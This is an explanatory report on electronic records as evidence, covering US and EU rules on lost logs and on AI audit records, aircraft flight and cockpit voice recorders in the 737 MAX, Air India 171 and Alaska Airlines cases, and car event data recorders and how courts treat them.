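In US federal courts, the penalty for losing electronic evidence depends mainly on intent. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit, didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't recover or replace it. The duty to preserve starts when the party can reasonably expect the lawsuit. A bank therefore hasn't broken this rule if its routine deletion erased the loan log before anyone complained.

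If the bank carelessly let the deletion continue after a lawyer's letter, and the loss harms the applicant's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear evidence about the deletion. The judge may impose harsher sanctions only after finding that the bank intended to deprive the applicant of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the log was unfavourable to the bank, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the bank.

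Some courts used to allow that presumption for mere negligence. The 2015 version of the rule ended this practice because its drafters reasoned that carelessly lost information could have favoured either side. That is logically fair, since a routine deletion erases good and bad entries alike. But the loss hurts the applicant more than the bank, which chose how long to keep the log, because the applicant has the burden of proof and may have no other evidence.

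The rule can still have serious consequences. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to preserve internal chats, which were deleted by default after 24 hours, and had intended to keep them out of litigation. The judge told the jury in Epic Games' antitrust case against Google that it could infer the missing chats were unfavourable to the company. The jury found for Epic, although nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed.

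A second copy can make the sanction unnecessary. In a Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla had not produced certain data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car. A separate law requiring a company to keep records does not settle whether sanctions apply under Rule 37(e), because, according to the drafters' notes, that duty may be unrelated to the lawsuit. An employer that broke California's four-year retention rule might therefore escape sanctions under Rule 37(e) if it had no reason to expect a claim.

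EU privacy law offers a limited argument against very short retention. In *Rijkeboer* (C-553/07, 2009), the city of Rotterdam kept a record for only one year of who had received a resident's data, but kept the data themselves for much longer. The Court of Justice held that this did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. A person could try the same argument against a bank that keeps a customer's file for ten years but the log of how it scored the customer for only six months.

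### When nobody made a record

Rule 37(e) covers information that a party lost, so it does not help against a company that never recorded anything. *I v. Finland*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, shows how a court can deal with records that were never made. The applicant, a nurse with HIV, worked at the public hospital that treated her and suspected that colleagues had read her patient file. The hospital could not tell her who had opened it, because its system showed only which departments had made the five most recent consultations, not which people. The system deleted that information once the file returned to the archive.

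The nurse lost in the Finnish courts because she could not prove that anyone had looked at the file unlawfully. The European Court held unanimously that Finland had violated her right to private life. It reasoned that the Finnish courts, by demanding that proof from her, had ignored the hospital's poor record-keeping. If the hospital had restricted access properly or kept a log of everyone who opened the file, she would have been in a better position to bring her case. Finland had to pay her almost €14,000 in damages, plus costs.

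The Court held the state responsible for failing to protect the data, without establishing that anyone had read the file. The missing log was a large part of the state's failure. This reasoning applies most readily to other public bodies that hold sensitive data, such as welfare offices. It is less useful against a private bank because the Court hears individuals' cases only against states, so a claimant would have to argue that the state had failed to make banks keep proper records.

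The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to private companies. It covers products, including software and AI, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can get a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take measures to protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut this presumption, and the claimant must still prove the damage and, generally, that the defect caused it.

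Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. What a missing log means then depends on why it is missing:

- If the manufacturer has the log and withholds it despite a court order, the court presumes a defect.
- If the law required the pump to have a logging function and it had none, the court should also presume a defect. Article 10 attaches this presumption to breaches of mandatory safety requirements, and the directive's recitals give a missing logging function as an example.
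- If the pump recorded a log and the manufacturer later deleted it under a lawful retention policy, neither presumption clearly applies. The log is no longer at the manufacturer's disposal, and the pump did have a logging function.

In the last case the patient could rely on another part of Article 10. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are at least likely. A manufacturer therefore takes some risk by deleting logs early. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the manufacturer can generally remain liable for ten years after the product went on the market. A manufacturer that keeps a log for only six months would seldom still have it when it needed to rebut a presumption.

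The second case gives Article 12 of the AI Act an effect beyond fines. Once Article 12 applies, a provider that leaves out the required logging may find it harder to defend an injury claim. The directive does not help the refused loan applicant, because it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

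Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive against a private manufacturer. The state's courts must instead apply the old national law, interpreting it as far as possible in line with the directive.

### Prosecutors and regulators ask about records

The US Justice Department has started to ask about records without requiring them. On 3 December 2026 it issued a memorandum on companies that develop or use "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. The memorandum is guidance for prosecutors to use "when evaluating corporate compliance programs" (Department of Justice, 2026). These programs are a company's internal arrangements for obeying the law, and prosecutors consider them when deciding whether to charge the company and on what terms to settle.

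Under the memorandum, prosecutors are to check whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI did, and of what people told it to do, what they decided, which warnings came up and how they acted. Robinson (2026) quotes this passage in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*, along with a question about whether the company can preserve evidence when an investigation begins.

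Prosecutors should also ask whether a decision to use zero data retention was reasonable given the risks. Zero data retention means that the supplier running the AI model does not store prompts and outputs, although exceptions vary. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, adds that prosecutors will consider whether the customer kept other evidence. This is reasonable because the customer can still keep its own log. A hospital, for example, could keep patients' details off a supplier's servers and still record each prompt and answer on its own servers.

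The DOJ memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular recordkeeping procedure, but the prospect of leniency gives companies a reason to keep logs. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a passage under which prosecutors "may credit a risk-based program" even if it failed to prevent misconduct. A company that cannot reconstruct what its AI agent did will find it harder to earn that credit. This incentive is much weaker for a company that sees little chance of a federal investigation. However, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

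New York's Department of Financial Services is at an earlier stage. On the same day, it asked firms and other interested parties for information about AI agents that deal with consumers. The questions cover four subjects, including the agents' actions and the controls on them, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). Robinson reports the department's warning that it is not always possible to tell whether the consumer or the agent took a given action. The department asked whether firms can distinguish the two, and how they record an agent's reasoning and the consumer's authorisation and keep those records as evidence. Replies are due by 16 February 2027 and will inform future policy.

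Some firms that rely on default settings will have few records to produce. Microsoft is testing separate identities in Entra, its identity service, for AI agents that run on an employee's computer, so that a company can see whether the agent or the employee requested access. But Robinson notes that Entra keeps sign-in and audit entries for only seven days on its free tier and 30 days on paid tiers, unless the company sends them elsewhere. Those entries also do not fully record the agent's work. If a customer disputed a transfer after six weeks, a firm that had kept the default settings would no longer have even the sign-in record.

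## What have aircraft flight recorders made possible?

Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct most airliner crashes, often within weeks, and manufacturers have redesigned aircraft as a result. The recorders have been less useful for deciding who was to blame, because they don't show what an aircraft's designers knew and the law is designed to keep some of an investigation's material out of court.

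### What a flight recorder stores

The EU AI Act lets providers decide what most logs contain, but US aviation law lists what flight recorders must record. *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (eCFR) names 91 parameters, starting with time, altitude and airspeed. They include the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the surfaces those controls move, so an investigator can compare what the pilots commanded with what the aircraft did. They also include the modes of the automatic flight controls. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88 parameters.

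The last three concern the rudder system of the Boeing 737. In 1991 and 1994, two 737s crashed in the United States after their rudders moved unexpectedly, killing everyone aboard. The first plane's recorder stored five parameters and the second's stored 13, but neither included the rudder's position, so the logs, though genuine, could not directly show what the rudder had done. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, needed more than four years to explain the second crash and only later revised its findings on the first.

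A recorder's usefulness also depends on how often it samples each parameter. It might store altitude once a second and vertical acceleration eight times a second. If it sampled the control wheel only twice a second, a pilot could turn the wheel and bring it back between samples, and the recording wouldn't show the movement. In 2008, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* raised the rate for certain parameters. The agency's rules now require eight samples a second for the main control inputs on newer airliners.

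The memory also has to survive the crash. ED-112A, a specification from the European standards body EUROCAE, sets the tests. The memory must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, a steel pin driven by a 227 kg weight falling three metres, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, and 30 days at the water pressure found 6,000 metres down.

The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and its own laboratory or a foreign one copies the recorder's memory. The copy is a long series of binary numbers. Suppose one of them is 1,024. If the aircraft's documents assign that position in the series to the heading and divide the full circle into 4,096 steps, the aircraft was pointing due east. The same number could be an engine temperature under another aircraft's documents. The US rule therefore requires airlines to keep enough documentation to convert the recorded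 data into real units. Someone must also compare recorded values with measured ones across each parameter's range to confirm that the conversion is right.

Airlines must preserve the data whether or not anyone is likely to sue. Under the same rule, the recorder must hold at least 25 hours of flight data. After an accident that ends the flight and requires immediate notice to the NTSB, the airline must remove the recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask. FAA's *AC 20 141B* notes that airlines also use the data to spot trends before an accident happens.

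### Safety investigations and court cases

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of a safety investigation and leaves blame and liability to separate proceedings. This separation is meant to help pilots and mechanics speak more openly, since the investigator is not building a case against them.

For the same reason, the annex restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and investigators' analyses outside the investigation. A country may release them only if its competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. The raw flight data are not on the annex's list of protected records. This seems sensible, because sensors record the same data even when fear of a lawsuit might keep a pilot from talking.

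US law applies the same separation in damages suits. A party generally cannot use discovery to obtain more of a cockpit voice recording than the NTSB has made public, unless a judge examines the material privately and decides that a fair trial requires it. Parties cannot use any part of the NTSB's accident report as evidence, but they can use the factual reports that NTSB staff prepare, and their own experts can analyse the flight data. A jury may therefore hear the parties' experts disagree about the cause of a crash without learning what the NTSB concluded.

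English courts have been more willing to admit such reports. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the family of a passenger who died in a biplane accident sued the pilot. He tried to exclude the report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, but the Court of Appeal admitted all of it, including its expert opinions, and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give it. English judges usually hear such cases without a jury, which reduces the risk that the court will simply adopt the report's conclusions.

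The High Court was more protective of the investigators' sources after a Hawker Hunter jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people. Sussex Police wanted the investigators' material for a criminal inquiry into the pilot. In 2016 the court released the cockpit film but not the pilot's statements to the investigators, because releasing them would discourage others from speaking to investigators. It also withheld the results of tests the investigators had commissioned. Prosecutors charged the pilot with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

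### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both aircraft were new 737 MAXs with an automatic system, MCAS, that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. If the pilots countered it with their electric trim switches, which move the same tail surface, it could act again five seconds after they released the switches.

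The Lion Air recorder held 1,790 parameters and about 69 hours of data. The data showed that the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. More than 20 times before the pilots lost control, an automatic command moved the tail to push the nose down, and they moved it back. The recorder also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Investigators could therefore compare two responses to the same fault on the same aircraft, which they can rarely do.

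On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The recorder captured four automatic nose-down commands. Investigators had to use these commands and the tail's position to infer whether the electric trim had power. They inferred that the crew had cut the power because the tail did not move after the third command. It moved again after the fourth, which suggests that the power was back on.

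The Lion Air data exposed the danger more than four months before the second crash. Boeing and the FAA responded in November 2018 with instructions for pilots, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. When the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, it relied on satellite tracking and wreckage because nobody had yet read the recorders from the Ethiopian crash. The redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in 2020, addresses the failures shown in the flight data by comparing both sensors and acting only once each time they detect too high an angle.

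The data did not settle every question about the cause. The recording showed a sudden false reading but not what had happened to the sensor. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB, which had the same recording, thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and criticised the report for including too little about the crew's actions.

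The flight data played a much smaller part in the legal proceedings:

| Outcome | What the flight data contributed | Other important evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign of MCAS, 2020 | The repeated commands and the false sensor readings | Boeing's design documents and flight tests |
| FAA revokes the certificate of the shop that repaired Lion Air's sensor, 2019 | The 21-degree error pointed to the sensor | The shop's records and procedures |
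| Fraud charge against Boeing, 2021 | MCAS had operated in both crashes | Emails and chat messages |
| Trial of a Boeing pilot, 2022 | Very little | Messages and testimony |
| Damages for Ethiopian 302 families | The sequence of events before the crash | Boeing's admission of liability, and testimony about the victims |

The fraud charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA before either crash. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. They had concealed that MCAS could now operate at much lower speeds than they had first described. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

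One of those pilots, Mark Forkner, had written to a colleague in 2016 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The message was as genuine as any flight recording and seemed far more incriminating, but the word "unknowingly" allowed an innocent reading.

Later that year, in Boeing's own case, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the people who died were legally victims of the fraud. He had heard experts argue that honest disclosure would have led to better training, and that better-trained pilots would have saved both aircraft. That argument depended on expert testimony because the recorders could only show what the pilots did with the training they had.

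In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms, and in 2025 prosecutors settled for a deal without a conviction. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that O'Connor dismissed the case that November at the prosecutors' request, although he disagreed with them.

In the families' damages suits, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of those killed in the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the families gave up claims for punitive damages in return. Trials since then have been about the amount of compensation. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband Mick died on the flight, heard the company admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time.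 The federal jury in Illinois awarded the family $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. It was the third jury to assess damages for the crash, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*. The flight data probably made liability hard to contest, but none of these juries had to decide what the data proved because Boeing had admitted liability.

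### Air India 171

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, including 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau described an unusually clear recording in its preliminary report, but the cause is still in dispute.

Each engine has a switch that controls its fuel supply. According to the report's timeline, reproduced in StratPost's *Timeline*, the aircraft lifted off at 08:08:39, and three seconds later both switches went from "run" to "cutoff". DW (2025) reports that they changed within a second of each other. The engines lost thrust. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. About ten seconds after the first change, the switches began to return to "run", too late for the engines to recover.

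The flight data record the state of each switch but not what changed it. A pilot might have moved both switches, deliberately or by mistake. A defective lock might have let them slip, or an electrical fault might have produced the change without any movement. The loss of thrust makes it unlikely that the recorder stored a false value. An accidental knock also seems improbable, because a pilot normally has to lift each switch over a lock before moving it. Neither point shows who, if anyone, moved the switches.

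The voice recording narrows the possibilities but does not settle the matter. If the question was sincere, the pilot who asked it believed that the other had moved the switches. The other pilot's denial could be true, mistaken or a lie. The preliminary report did not identify the speakers, but cockpit recorders normally use separate channels for the two pilots' microphones, so the investigators probably know who said what. A cockpit camera might have shown who moved the switches, if anyone did, though perhaps not why. The NTSB has recommended cockpit image recorders for airliners since 2000, but pilots' unions oppose them and the FAA does not require them.

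Later tests have not cleared this up. In July 2026 the Indian government announced that an examination had found no abnormality in a switch's locking mechanism. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) describes the switch as part of the crashed aircraft, but The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) reports that Boeing ran the test because a pilot had reported a defect on a different flight that February. If the second account is right, the test provides little evidence about the switches on flight 171. IANS adds that investigators were still examining the thrust control module, the cockpit unit that contains the switches.

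India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) says the inquiry aims to find the probable causes and contributory factors, in line with Annex 13. Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025) notes that the preliminary report drew no conclusions and assigned no blame. Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026) reports that, on the first anniversary of the crash, the investigators repeated that they had never meant the report to do either. But they had published the pilots' exchange in paraphrase, without names or context, which invited the public to assign blame.

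The captain's father has asked India's Supreme Court to order a separate, independent investigation. Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the court on 18 November 2026 that the official investigation was at its "fag end". The lawyer asked for an adjournment of two to three weeks. The investigators had not published a final report by then.

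### The Alaska Airlines door plug and the 25-hour rule

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reports that nobody pulled the circuit breaker that would have stopped it. By the time anyone retrieved the recorder, newer sound had overwritten the whole flight. Europe required recorders on aircraft built since 2021 to keep 25 hours (Carrier Management, 2024).

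The lost audio would have helped investigators study how the crew coped with the emergency and communicated through oxygen masks, but it would not have explained why the panel came off. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that four bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Factory workers had opened the plug to allow a repair nearby and closed it without the bolts. The missing record of that work was a more damaging gap than the lost audio. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection, but nobody created one, and no worker the NTSB asked knew who had opened the plug.

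Other investigations have had to manage without cockpit audio. In 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where other aircraft were waiting, and flew over two of them before climbing away. Newer audio overwrote the cockpit recording before the airline realised how serious the incident was. The NTSB could trace the aircraft's path but had no direct evidence of what the pilots thought they were looking at. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites an NTSB list of 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recordings were overwritten, and at least 14 more since then.

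Congress ordered longer recordings in May 2024, and the FAA issued its rule on 2 February 2026. FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* sets out the dates:

| Aircraft | When the 25-hour requirement applies |
|---|---|
| New airliners, and new aircraft designed for airlines with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
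| Other new aircraft under 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners, and existing aircraft designed for airlines with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

The last two groups of new aircraft need the longer recording only if the law already requires them to carry a voice recorder.

For a new aircraft, the FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs no more than about $5,200 extra compared with one that has a shorter recording time. Replacing a working recorder costs more, since new units start at around $25,000. The FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule partly for that reason, but Congress had already set the 2030 deadline for most airliners, which applies without further action by the FAA.

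Pilots' main objection was that employers or prosecutors might use the recordings, since 25 hours of audio can include conversations from earlier, uneventful flights. The FAA replied that it may not itself use cockpit recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. But it acknowledged that it cannot control what an airline does with a recording once the recorder is returned, which left the concern about employers largely unanswered. Some pilots also warned that crews would speak less freely in the cockpit, which could make flying less safe. The FAA decided that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns.

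A longer recording makes overwriting less likely, but a recorder that stays switched on still erases its oldest sound. If nobody reported an incident on an aircraft that flies ten hours a day, the recorder would erase the sound of it on the third day. The NTSB therefore also wants airlines to have effective procedures for saving the recording after an incident.

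## How reliable are car crash recorders as evidence?

Car crash recorders provide good evidence of a car's speed, whether the driver braked and whether the driver's seat belt was fastened, but poor evidence of why the car behaved as it did. They also store far less data than flight recorders. US rules currently require a car's event data recorder (EDR) to save only five seconds from before the crash and a fraction of a second from the crash itself.

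### How the recorder works

An event data recorder (EDR) is usually part of the module that controls the airbags. While the car is running, it holds the latest few seconds of data in temporary memory and continually overwrites them. When an event triggers the recorder, it copies those seconds to permanent memory and adds data from the crash. Because a crash can cut off the battery, capacitors in the module store enough charge for the recorder to finish saving the data.

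Part 563 of the federal transport regulations sets the US format for crash recorder data. The vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reproduces the rules in *Event Data Recorders* (2023). A recorder is triggered when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another single-use restraint fires. This threshold can miss crashes that kill people outside the car. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2.4 km/h, so the recorder may save nothing.

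If an airbag fires, the recorder must lock the data against overwriting. Data from other events need not be locked. Once the memory is full, the manufacturer can choose whether a new event replaces an old one or goes unrecorded. A driver who keeps using the car after a minor collision may therefore lose the record of it if another collision occurs.

Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale within 90 days of a model's first sale. The tool connects to the car's diagnostic port or directly to the module, copies the data without changing the original, and produces a report. An outside expert can therefore usually read a car's record without the manufacturer's help, which is rarely true of a bank's or an employer's log.

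Part 563 does not require manufacturers to fit an EDR, only to follow the format if they do. Nearly all of them do. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had a recorder that met the rules. Every such recorder must save 15 items, including these:

| Item | When the recorder samples it | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Twice a second for 5 seconds before the crash | ±1 km/h |
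| Accelerator pedal or throttle | Twice a second for 5 seconds before the crash | ±5% |
| Brake, on or off | Twice a second for 5 seconds before the crash | None set |
| Driver's seat belt, fastened or not | Once, 1 second before the crash | None set |
| Change in speed during the crash | 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second | ±10% |
| Time at which the front airbag fired | Once | ±2 milliseconds |

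Two of the other items help to authenticate the record and show whether it is complete. One indicates whether the recorder finished writing the file. The other is the number of times the car had been switched on by the time of the recorded crash, which can be compared with the count the reading tool reports at download. If the counts are 4,012 and 4,013, the recorded event is recent and probably the crash in question. If the second count is 4,300, the data may come from an earlier collision.

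### What the recorder can miss

Suppose a driver is travelling at 72 km/h and sees a cyclist ahead. The driver presses the brake 1.4 seconds before the crash, releases it 0.3 seconds later and then steers. A recorder that takes two samples a second would store this:

| Time before the crash | Speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 72 km/h | Off |
| 1.5 s | 72 km/h | Off |
| 1.0 s | 67 km/h | Off |
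| 0.5 s | 67 km/h | Off |
| 0 s | 67 km/h | Off |

The speeds suggest that the driver braked, because a coasting car does not lose 5 km/h in half a second. A prosecutor who looked only at the last column could miss this and tell a jury that the driver never braked. If the driver had pressed the pedal more lightly, the speeds would not have shown the braking either. A reader could also overestimate the braking, because a single "on" between two "off" entries could mean a brief tap or a press of almost a full second. The brake entry doesn't show how hard the driver pressed.

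The timing is less precise than it appears in the table. Under Part 563, a sample labelled "1 second before" can come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. A car at 72 km/h covers 20 metres in a second, so even if the recorded speed is correct, the car's position at that speed could be off by 20 metres. The different items are also not synchronised, which makes it hard to prove that the driver braked before steering.

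### The change to 20 seconds

In December 2024 NHTSA increased the required recording from five seconds at two samples a second to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. The change covers speed, accelerator and brake, as well as steering, engine speed, anti-lock braking and stability control if the car records them. In the example above, a recorder that meets the new rule would show the brake as "on" in three or four consecutive samples. But the amendment did not change the timing tolerance, so a recorder could comply by taking ten precise samples a second and still place the whole series up to a second too early.

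The longer period came from a Virginia Tech study that Congress had required. According to NHTSA, the researchers first examined records of real crashes and found that five seconds of data missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 64% of crashes at intersections, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. They then used data from volunteers whose cars had carried instruments during everyday driving, and concluded that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90% of cases. Without intersections, which take a long time to approach and cross, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

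Some manufacturers and engineers thought the change was excessive. General Motors already recorded eight seconds and said that was more than enough to understand a crash. A committee of the engineering body SAE said the extra seconds would nearly always show a car driving steadily. Those seconds may be unnecessary for studying how a car performed, but steady driving can matter a great deal in court. For example, a driver who passes a stop sign at a constant 60 km/h has broken the law, but a five-second record might begin after the car has passed the sign.

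The new requirement was due to cover most new cars from 1 September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed it. It will now apply to 25% of each manufacturer's vehicles with recorders built from 1 September 2028, rising each September to 50% in 2029, 75% in 2030 and 100% in 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033. Manufacturers had argued that some models would need more memory and larger capacitors, and that they might have to switch off the recorders in cars they could not redesign in time. NHTSA estimates that the upgrade will cost $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder.

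For several years, therefore, two cars in the same crash may hold very different records. If one saved 20 seconds of data and the other saved five, the jury will see more of one driver's conduct than of the other's, and lawyers should make sure jurors understand why.

### Tests against laboratory instruments

Researchers can test an EDR by crashing a car that also carries laboratory instruments and comparing the two sets of measurements. The best-known comparisons are more than a decade old. In 2005, Niehoff and colleagues published results from 37 crash tests of General Motors, Ford and Toyota vehicles. When the recorder captured the whole crash, its figure for the change in speed was off by nearly 6% on average. Those recorders predate Part 563, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

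In 2013 Tsoi and colleagues examined 41 recorders from model year 2012 cars that had hit a solid barrier at 56 km/h. The recorded speed before impact differed from the laboratory's measurement by about 0.6 km/h on average, or 1%, and the recorded change in speed differed by about 4%. The 75 recorders from side-impact tests that Tsoi and colleagues reported on the following year were less accurate. The recorded sideways change in speed was wrong by about 4 km/h on average, or roughly 16%, and was usually too low. Every recorder that stored seat belt status stored it correctly.

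These are good results for speed in a frontal crash, but speed is unusually easy to record accurately in a laboratory test because the car rolls straight into the barrier without braking. Many cars calculate speed from the rotation of the wheels or the transmission, so the recorded speed can be far too low if the wheels lock in a skid, or too high if they spin on ice. The belt results are also limited because crash-test dummies normally wear their belts, so the tests mostly show that a recorder doesn't report a fastened belt as unfastened. The sensor is in the buckle, so a driver who fastened the belt behind their back would appear to be wearing it.

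Part 563 requires most of the data to survive government crash tests in the correct format, but exempts the brake, throttle and engine-speed readings because those systems do not operate normally in these tests. Regulators therefore check braking data less than speed data, although braking is often the main issue in court.

Experts sometimes also use data from a car's other computers, such as its cameras or entertainment system. These data require even more caution. Boehm (2021) found that it is very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to give reliable margins of error for them, because manufacturers usually did not intend the data for reconstructing crashes.

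### Why the car behaved as it did

The record is least helpful when the driver blames the car, because its accelerator reading comes from the pedal's sensor. If the record shows the accelerator at 100% and the brake off, the obvious explanation is that the driver pressed the wrong pedal, but a faulty sensor could send the same signal with nobody's foot on the pedal. To find out which happened, an investigator has to examine the pedal, its sensor and the software. This problem became prominent in the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyotas.

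The record also does not show the colour of the traffic light, the position of the other car or who was driving. Investigators get these details from witnesses, cameras and marks on the road.

The data are still a valuable check on drivers' accounts. Tschech and Weber (2025), in *Zuverlässigkeit von Fahrerangaben in der Verkehrsunfallforschung*, report that a German accident research team repeatedly finds differences between driver interviews and vehicle data. Memory is unreliable after a crash, and a driver facing prosecution has a reason to report a lower speed.

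### US courts and the warrant question

US courts have generally accepted EDR data as reliable enough to admit. In *Bachman v. General Motors* (Illinois, 2002), a driver blamed her crash on an airbag that she said had fired without cause, and an appeal court upheld the use of the recorder's data in the company's defence. In *Matos v. State* (2005), a Florida appeal court approved the use of EDR data against a driver whose recorder showed 114 mph shortly before a fatal crash, and considered such data generally accepted among accident reconstruction experts. The other side can still challenge how the expert interpreted the data, including what happened between samples.

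Defendants have had more success challenging how the police obtained the data. In *State v. Worsham* (2017), the same Florida court excluded a recorder's data from a prosecution over a crash that killed a passenger. Police had downloaded the data from the impounded car 12 days after the crash without a warrant. The majority compared the recorder to a mobile phone, which police generally need a warrant to search, and held that the driver had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the data. A dissenting judge argued that anyone on the road could have seen the car's speed and braking. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

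Georgia's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Mobley v. State* (2019) without deciding whether the data were private. After a crash that killed two people, police entered a driver's car at the scene and downloaded data showing that he had been driving at nearly 100 mph. The court held that physically entering the car to obtain the data was a search. An officer got a warrant for the recorder the next day, but the data were still inadmissible because the police had not been seeking a warrant when they downloaded them.

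The *Mobley* reasoning seems sounder, because it does not depend on treating a few seconds of driving on a public road as secret. But courts disagree, and in *People v. Diaz* (2013) a California appeal court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in a car's recorded speed and braking. Police elsewhere can avoid the uncertainty by getting a warrant, which should seldom be difficult after a fatal crash. Waiting for one carries little risk if an airbag fired, because the data are locked and the police can hold the car.

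The federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others may retrieve the data only under listed exceptions, which include the owner's consent, a court's authorisation, a federal safety investigation, emergency medical care and anonymised safety research. The Act sets no penalty for violations and does not require courts to exclude unlawfully obtained data. Its main effect on a person injured by another driver is that they may need a court order to get the data. They also have to act quickly, because nothing in Part 563 obliges an owner or insurer to keep a wrecked car.

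### The European restriction

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires a recorder that the driver cannot switch off, but the law restricts what authorities may use it for. The requirement has covered new types of car since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024. *EDR in Europe*, a page by the crash investigators' group EUDARTS, gives January 2026 and January 2029 as the corresponding dates for trucks and buses.

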